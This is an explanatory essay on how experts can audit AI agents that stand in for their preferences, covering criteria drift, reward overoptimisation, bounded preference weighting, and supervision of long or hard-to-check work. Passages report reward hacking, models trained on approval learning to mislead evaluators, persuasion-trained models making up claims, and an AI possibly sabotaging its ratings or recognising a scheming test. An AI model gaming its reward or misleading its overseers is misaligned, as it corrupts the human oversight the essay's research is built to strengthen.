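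A score pooled across experts can hide whose judgement an agent follows. Suppose two microscopists disagree on 30% of pairs. One agent always sides with the first microscopist, so it matches her on 100% of pairs and her colleague on 70%. Another agent sides with each of them on half of the disputed pairs, so it matches both on 85%. Both agents have a pooled score of 85%, but the first microscopist would much prefer the first agent. Faithfulness should therefore be measured against a named expert or reported separately for each one.

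Before anyone trains separate agents, the experts should discuss a few of the pairs they disagree on. If they understood the question differently, a clearer question may resolve the disagreement. If they understood it the same way and still disagree, collecting more votes won't help, and someone has to decide whose judgement the agent should follow.

### When the expert's criteria change

Experts also change their criteria as they see more results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets as good or bad, and build automatic checks from their grades. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun,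 but later accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

The team called this criteria drift. Some participants changed earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with his previous grades. A consistency score would have rewarded him for misreporting his judgement. The people running a test should not show an expert her old votes during it or praise her for repeating them.

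Drift in experts' ratings can also make an agent seem to improve. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas, adjusted an AI evaluator to match their ratings, and used it to choose a second set. The researchers rated the second set 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale. But each had also rated the same human-written idea both times, typically about three weeks apart, and those ratings rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each researcher's shift on the repeated idea, the study found no improvement. Both rises were small enough to be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that studies should include a repeated item than that ratings generally rise.

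Researchers did not measurably change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons, because an expert's votes change systematically only if she starts to weigh area, noise or symmetry differently.

The microscopist can watch for this by keeping about ten early pairs as controls and voting on them again from time to time, without seeing her old answers. One reversal means little, because with e at 0.27 she would contradict an old vote 39% of the time even if her preferences had not changed. The probability of eight or more reversals in ten by chance is about 1%. If she reversed that many, and most of the new votes favoured the more symmetrical loop, symmetry would probably matter more to her than before.

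What she should do with an old vote depends on the pattern:

| Result of repeated blind votes | Likely explanation | What to do with the old vote |
|---|---|---|
| She reverses it every time, but similar old votes stand | A slip | Overturn it |
| Her answers go both ways | No clear preference | Record a tie |
| She reverses it and similar votes in the same direction | Changed criteria | Retire it, along with the similar votes |

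Retiring a vote keeps it on file with its date but leaves it out of the fit. An expert overturns a vote that was a mistake, and retires one that was right by the standard she held at the time. When she scores the agent, she should therefore not count it as an error if the agent matched her old standard while she still held it. The distinction also helps her decide which other votes to re-examine, since a slip affects one pair and a new criterion may affect dozens.

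The expert should retire an old vote only on the basis of a new vote she cast without seeing the agent's. If seeing the agent's vote changed her mind, retiring her old vote would remove the evidence that she ever disagreed with the agent.

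## What goes wrong when the agent's preferences decide what is tried next?

A faithfulness test measures how often the agent matches the expert on randomly chosen pairs. In a search, the agent's preferences also help determine what the microscope measures next and which loop counts as the best so far. An item can score highly because it is good or because the agent overrates it, and a search for high scores finds both.

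Suppose the agent's score for each item is the item's true value to the expert plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This agent agrees with the expert's true preference on 75% of random pairs. Among 100 items, the highest score is about 3.55 on average. Value and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the top-scoring item's true value averages only about 1.77.

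| Items to choose from | Score of the agent's choice | True value of that choice | True value of the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Searching more items still improves the result in this example, but the overestimate also grows, from 1.09 to 2.72. This can happen even with an unbiased agent, because its errors average zero over all the items but not over the items it picks.

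A rare, large error does more harm. Suppose one loop in 50 has an electrical spike, and the agent scores spiked loops above all clean ones. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one spiked loop and one clean one, so the flaw would barely affect the results of a test on random pairs. But when the agent chooses from 100 loops, there is an 87% chance that at least one is spiked, and the agent will then pick a spiked loop. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible answers to a prompt, where the language model writes the worst answer only 2% of the time but that answer has the highest reward. Reward and quality are correlated on the model's usual output, yet strong optimisation for reward pushes the model towards the worst answer.

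### Discoveries with no close relative

px-BO's agent tends to make the opposite mistake with new loops, because it judges each one by a stand-in that can't outrank the current best. The less a discovery resembles earlier loops, the less its stand-in reveals about it. Biswas and colleagues object to fixed formulas partly because a formula written in advance may not suit what turns up in unfamiliar territory. Their agent's stand-ins have the same weakness.

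A loop's rating is also harder to correct when it is too low than when it is too high. An overrated loop that becomes the current best appears in a vote every round, so the expert keeps seeing it. An underrated loop comes up much less often, and its low utility steers the Gaussian process away from similar parts of the film. px-BO brings back two random earlier loops as opponents in each round, so a loop measured in round 5 of 50 will be in about three such comparisons on average. But the agent casts those votes using the loop's existing utility, so it will tend to repeat its mistake, which is most likely to be corrected in the audit.

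px-BO holds audits every five or ten rounds, whatever the search has found. It could also call the expert when a loop is unfamiliar, meaning that even its closest match is not very similar. She would then judge a possible discovery, the kind of loop that made px-BO's corrections jump, before the search moved away from it. Some unfamiliar loops will be failed measurements, but she can dismiss those quickly.

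A new front-runner is another good reason to consult the expert. It is the item most likely to be overrated, and expected improvement is measured against its value. Since the agent's votes in px-BO can't put a new loop in first place, the trigger should include any loop whose stand-in is the current best or close to it. Some scheduled or random checks would still be necessary, because some discoveries, like loop 15, look familiar.

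### Good agreement, poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested whether a judge whose scores agree with reference scores on average also chooses well. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

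Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives those answers low scores can still fail to pick the best of the four. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Adding an obviously bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the good ones.

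If values and errors follow bell curves, a judge achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation between its scores and the true values. In the example with 100 items, both are 0.71. Five judges in a smaller test roughly followed this rule. The best had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, and the worst had 0.23 and achieved 18.6%. The microscopist should therefore test her agent on pairs of good loops, since random pairs will include many easy ones that don't affect the final choice.

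LLM judges can also become less accurate during a search. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied AI agents that improve machine-learning code by making a change, running a full training job and keeping the change if the result is better. LLM judges compared pairs of proposed changes without seeing the results. Each judge saw a pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it picked the same change twice. Overall, 77.6% of the verdicts were right, but accuracy fell from 82.8% early in a search to 56.9% once three or more successful changes were in place. Yet the share of pairs on which the judges reached a verdict rose from 76% to 85%.

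Late decisions may be harder, because the easy improvements have already been made. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on. But the judges were right on 83.5% of their late verdicts when they saw the results of the few most similar past attempts, whereas showing them the whole history raised accuracy only to 70.8%. An LLM judge standing in for an expert might similarly benefit from seeing the expert's corrections on similar pairs, though Ji and Ding's judges were predicting measured results rather than a person's taste.

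Better choices also improved the search. In one of Ji and Ding's live tests, an agent improved the code's result by 6.9% over 100 experiments when it proposed several changes and ran the first one. Letting a judge choose among the proposals raised the improvement to 8.4%, and giving the judge the relevant past results raised it to 10.7%.

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compared an automatic score with the preferences of 305 people. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. An AI agent ran 50 experiments on how to train a small language model, guided by the model's agreement with preference labels from GPT-4. A researcher then asked the same AI to review the work so far and suggest something new, which led to two more training recipes. Participants made 1,507 comparisons between answers from four trained models and answers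 from the untrained one.

Ranking the four trained models by score gives the same order as the participants' ranking, except that the top two are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.80, but with only four models a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The swap is also weak evidence that the score misorders the top two, because participants who compared them directly chose the higher-scoring model 52.1% of the time, with a plausible range of 43.2% to 60.9%.

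The agent's own search is a clearer example of choosing an overrated item. Its 18th experiment scored 0.508, the only result above the untrained model's 0.500. The agent kept the change after that single run. When it later tried to get back to that result, training failed and the score was 0.454. It continued to build on the 18th experiment anyway and finished at 0.492. Prolific ran the search only once, so we can't tell how often this happens, but repeating a surprisingly good experiment before building on it is a simple precaution.

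### When a model can create what it is scored on

A language model in training, unlike px-BO, creates the items that are scored, and some of its answers may score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Overoptimisation means increasing the reward so far that true quality stops improving or declines.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against those. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output has moved from where it started, but beyond some point it fell. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that optimisation may lead to styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the training comparisons, so the reward model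 has little basis for scoring them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. Their formula says that the gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The theory treats the items' values as unrelated, so a vote reveals nothing about items outside it. M votes can cover at most 2M items, and the best of 2M random values rises only with the square root of the logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and therefore multiplies the possible gain by only about 1.4.

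Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They advise increasing K with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the information in the votes, and a larger one risks overoptimisation by the language model. All the preferences came from the gold model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula would work with a human expert's votes.

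According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also finds overoptimisation in newer training methods that have no separate reward model, and in systems that only choose among finished answers.

A flawed score doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a score still ranks items correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount. A score can also rise while quality stays the same. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the LLM judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

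### Limiting the influence of preferences

Some search methods limit the damage by restricting how much preferences can affect the choice of experiment. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called CoExBO for goals that an instrument can measure, such as a battery electrolyte's conductivity. The expert first compares pairs of settings and says which is more likely to be the best one. In each round, CoExBO proposes one setting based on the measurements alone and another that also uses her preferences. She picks one, and the laboratory tests it.

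CoExBO combines the two sources of information according to their uncertainty. Let m be the variance of the prediction from measurements, p the variance of the prediction from preferences, and t the round. The preferences then have a weight of

m / (m + p + γt²m)

The term γt²m is the decay term. It makes the preferences count for less in each round, at a speed set by the constant γ. Adachi and colleagues used a γ of 0.01. HL-MBO, the method in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, keeps the same rule with a γ of 0.1. If m and p are equal, the weights are:

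| Round | Weight of preferences in CoExBO | Weight of preferences in HL-MBO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.4% |

Both methods have a "no-harm guarantee". Adachi and colleagues define regret as the shortfall from the best possible result. They prove that, as the number of rounds grows without limit, the regret with preferences approaches the regret without them, even if the preferences are wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover the early rounds, when bad advice has the most influence. HL-MBO's fusion tests were limited to ten experiments, about as many as a laser facility can run in a day, so misleading preferences could waste several of them before the decay took effect.

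The experiments are more reassuring than the guarantee alone. On most tasks, HL-MBO matched a leading method that uses no human input, even when the researchers chose the worst region of the search space for its preference votes. In CoExBO's battery tests, one expert kept trusting their own preferences even as the measurement model improved. The decay protects a search against such an expert because the two proposals gradually become the same, but it discards good advice at the same rate.

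Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, replaced the decay with a permanent limit. A language model translates an expert's description, its own knowledge or both into a belief π for every setting, from 0 (unpromising) to 1 (promising). HapBO multiplies the acquisition function by

1 − α + απ

where α, the trust in the belief, is at most 0.9. The multiplier therefore always lies between 0.1 and 1. In the earlier example of expected improvement, one setting scored 0.115 and another 0.0004. Even if the expert dismissed the first and favoured the second, the first would still win by 0.0115 to 0.0004.

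For expected improvement with noise-free measurements, Giroux and colleagues prove that a wrong belief worsens the limit on regret by a factor of at most ten. The factor depends only on α and on π, the belief at the true best setting. When α is 0.9, the factor is 10 if π is 0, about 1.8 if π is 0.5, and 1 if π is 1. A belief that is right about the best setting therefore doesn't worsen the limit, however wrong it is about other settings.

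A factor of ten is still large in a short search. If regret fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of experiments, making up a tenfold difference would take 100 times as many experiments. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading belief can leave HapBO behind an ordinary search when the budget is small. But a good belief can help a lot. In tests on recordings of muscle responses to brain stimulation in rats, a language model's own belief brought no improvement, but adding one sentence from a human expert let HapBO match the ordinary search's final result in less than half as many trials.

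### When the expert's taste is the objective

These guarantees all depend on measuring the quantity the search is trying to maximise. An expert's misjudgement doesn't change an electrolyte's conductivity, so the measurements can eventually outweigh her mistake. px-BO has only utilities fitted to votes, and the agent cast most of those votes. If px-BO adopted HapBO's multiplier, it would at best be guaranteed to find the loop with the highest fitted utility, even if the expert disliked that loop.

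The limits could still be useful if they applied to the agent's votes instead of the expert's. The system would treat her unaided votes as measurements and the agent's votes as advice, giving the advice a weight that was small or that shrank as her votes accumulated. A long search would then increasingly follow her judgement, including any consistent mistakes, and would need a steady supply of new votes from her. None of the three methods includes a proof for this arrangement, and a search of 50 rounds may be too short to benefit from one.

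The expert can also make the final choice herself. In the example with 100 items, the agent's first choice has an expected true value of 1.77. If she picks the best of the agent's top five without error, the expected value rises to about 2.3, close to the 2.51 of a perfect choice. She needs only four comparisons if she compares the winner of each with the next item, and she should make them without seeing the agent's scores. The gain would be smaller if her judgements were inconsistent, and she cannot choose a loop that the agent left off the list.

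## Can experts still correct agents whose work is hard to judge?

The audits described so far depend on an expert being able to tell which of two items is better when she sees both. The microscopist can do this because two loops fit on one screen and the standard is her own preference. She may make a mistake, get tired or be swayed by the agent's vote, but asking her again or hiding the vote reduces those errors.

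The assumption can fail in three ways for other kinds of work. The work may be too long to read, as when an agent has spent an hour writing code and running experiments. Judging it may take knowledge the expert lacks. Or its quality may become clear only later, as with a battery cell that performs well for a week but fails within a year.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a picture without defining one, and the microscopist's choice between loops is similar. When judgement is systematically flawed, asking more people can make the errors worse. If each expert picks the better item 40% of the time, the majority of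 five independent experts will be right only 32% of the time.

### When the work is too long to read

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent, Faraday, to redo published experiments. For each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to reproduce the figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. The finished figure is a poor guide to the quality of the work. One task tested whether skills learned by exploring a game carry over to new problems. The best attempt by the language model Claude supplied ready-made skills, including ones that solved the new problems, so it skipped the learning that the task was meant to test. An expert has to read the code or the transcript to notice this.

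The experts in this study had PhDs or were working towards them. They received the paper, the missing figure, and each attempt's transcript and code, but were not told which system had produced it. They earned £150 for ranking three or six attempts. Six attempts make 15 pairs, so each comparison cost at least £10.

In the first of two studies, 19 experts produced 76 rankings on ten tasks, chosen because two AI judges disagreed about them. One judge used a rubric written for each task, and the other used the same general instructions throughout. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, tau is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus one, which gives the last column:

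| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Expert and rubric judge | 0.19 | 60% |
| Expert and general judge | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the general judge | 0.46 | 73% |

When the two judges ordered a pair differently, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance. The experts might agree more on less contentious tasks. These figures also can't distinguish careless rankings from real differences of opinion about what makes a good replication.

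The second study used clearer cases, in which the rubric judge had scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both Claude's and OpenAI Codex's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eleven experts made 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by each agent, and put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. The same judge had provided the rewards that trained Faraday, so these were the attempts it was most likely to overrate, and the experts' usual agreement with it is reassuring. But as Falck and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

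Agreement was much higher in the benchmark from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators compared 291 pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, 0.81 for handling irrelevant or missing tools, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. If the annotators chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of pairs, compared with 65% for Falck and colleagues' experts.

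The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues had three AI judges score the trajectories, discarded cases that remained ambiguous, and kept only pairs whose label was confirmed by a further AI comparison. The annotators also followed a rubric for each kind of task. Neither study shows how often experts would agree on randomly chosen pairs of long work without a rubric.

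AI judges aren't reliable enough to do the reading alone. The best judge in this benchmark averaged 70% accuracy, and several did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls and to overlook a user's change of plan if the agent had carried out the original plan well.

Some work is easier to judge by using it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents. Users requested a website, tried two versions for one to ten minutes in total, and voted without knowing which model had built which. The dataset leaves out ties and websites that failed to build. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the users' votes 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, and 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot. Agreement rose to 69.1% when another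 AI agent operated the websites and recorded what happened, but a second LLM judge didn't improve with the recordings. A reward model trained on similar votes and recordings reached about 70%.

The recordings helped more with finding specific faults. Chi and colleagues turned users' complaints about games into requirements, for example that the player must be able to stand on a platform. AI agents that read only the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements, and agents that also played the game recognised 71.1%. A recording could also save an expert time, because a few seconds of a character falling through the floor are easier to judge than thousands of lines of code.

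### When the expert lacks knowledge or must wait

Plenty of time to read doesn't help an expert who lacks the necessary knowledge. One option is to divide the work into parts that are easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgements, and that someone has to combine the answers. Suppose ten experiments suggest that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false, the probability is at least 5%, so an expert could approve every experiment and still be badly wrong about the system.

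Agents can also make mistakes that experts don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the file name. The AI system being tested could then recognise the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

When the quality of work becomes clear only later, experience can sometimes correct the expert's judgement. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but the field abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Similarly, a battery team could record its votes and overturn those that a year of use proved wrong, but the agent would have spent that year learning from the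 mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judging whether a powerful AI system is safe to release cannot wait for such evidence, because the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

### Does training on approval hide errors?

Corrections can make the remaining errors harder to find, even if the agent improves. Suppose an agent makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and the expert catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. She finds 62 of the 100. Retraining then removes most of the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones, leaving 6 obvious and 36 subtle. She finds about 13 of these 42, so her catch rate has fallen from 62% to 30% although her skill hasn't changed. An expert who plants errors to estimate her catch rate would need to make them subtler as the agent improves.

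Training on human approval may also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. On questions about long stories, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model was trained with a reward model made for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% after it was trained with a general one.

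Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. In 86–88% of the examples, the model was given too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward answers for being plausible, not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people or the training with the other reward model.

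The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they hid the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, but not of withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer. The experiment is better evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge can find the truth than about training on human approval in general.

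Other studies support the concern that optimising for approval can make models misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback increased both evaluators' satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs made up more claims, though this is an extreme case because honesty was not rewarded. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain.

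### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, another paper from the UK AI Security Institute, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. The examples below apply them to an expert's audit:

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A loop looks better because the one before it was very noisy |
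| Plural and contested values | Two microscopists disagree about how much noise matters |
| Limited attention and throughput | An expert has ten minutes to read an hour of an agent's work |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | An expert can't tell what a rejected experiment would have found |
| Expertise-limited verification | A chemist can't check the statistics behind a proposed drug |

Comparisons are vulnerable to the first bottleneck. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, points out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. An expert's vote between two loops might therefore depend on which other loops were on the screen.

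Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the central task is to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work, including work that people can't check unaided. This is a middle position in a disagreement about how far we can rely on human judgement.

### Does a person have to stay in the loop?

Jain and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because they are the authority on their own preferences. Those preferences change, and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Jain and colleagues also warn that a capable AI system might sabotage its ratings, so people need some way to check them.

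*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that training AI to match observed human behaviour builds human biases into it. These biases could prevent the AI from making scientific discoveries that don't fit a human perspective. One can go further and argue that if an AI could accurately predict a committee's decisions, nobody would need to convene the committee, so there would be none to manipulate. But someone would still have to compare the predictions with real people's decisions, and repeat the comparison as their values changed.

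Much of the disagreement disappears if preferences are separated from facts. No outside measurement can prove the microscopist's preference wrong. But whether a replication tests the original paper's claim is a question of fact. An expert's judgement is only evidence about it, and an AI system may have better evidence. A vote on a long piece of work often mixes preferences with facts, so an expert could first check the factual requirements, with whatever help is reliable, and then vote on what remains a matter of judgement.

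Even on factual questions, people can improve on the results of an AI system that is more accurate than they are. This is called complementarity. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6% of all the sentences, less often than the AI assistant. People still improved the result by judging the sentences where the assistant was least confident. This worked because the assistant's confidence predicted its errors well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the assistant's on the sentences that were difficult for the assistant.

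However, even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The published percentages imply that the assistant made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences that no person reviewed. Jain and colleagues also cite a review showing that human-AI teams often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

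### Using AI critiques in an audit

An AI critic could read both items in full and point the expert to possible faults. For a replication, it might identify the line of code where an agent typed in a result instead of calculating it. The expert could check that line in a minute without reading the whole transcript. The critic could also explain a statistical error that the expert would not have recognised. Critiquing both items, rather than only the one the agent rejected, makes the critic less likely to favour the agent's vote.

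The critic will also miss some faults. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. An expert who checks only the faults the critic lists will miss the ones it overlooked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) recommends judging each criticism separately by whether it is correct, significant and supported by evidence. Two AI reviewers can look equally good overall even if one exaggerates minor problems and the other misses serious ones.

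Experts who read the same critique may also make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so the narrower range could be due to chance, and we don't know which ratings were better. But if the shared critique did pull the four ratings together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who judged the paper independently.

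People also struggle to recognise a bad adviser unless they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When participants never saw the correct answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Advisers were also more persuasive in conversation than when they only stated their answer, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion.

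These results are a particular problem for work whose quality shows only later, because the expert can't find out in time whether the critic was right. Where faults can be checked, Jones and colleagues' results suggest showing her soon after each audit which criticisms were correct. They also suggest giving her a fixed list of criticisms instead of a conversation.

The form of the critique also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed people two full arguments for opposite verdicts, they judged no more accurately than without help, although search results and quotations alone had improved their accuracy. In an audit of long work, the equivalent evidence would be line numbers, quotations and recordings from both items, with no verdict. The expert would see it after casting a first vote. The audit could also include a few criticisms known to be false, to test whether she checks them before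 changing her mind.
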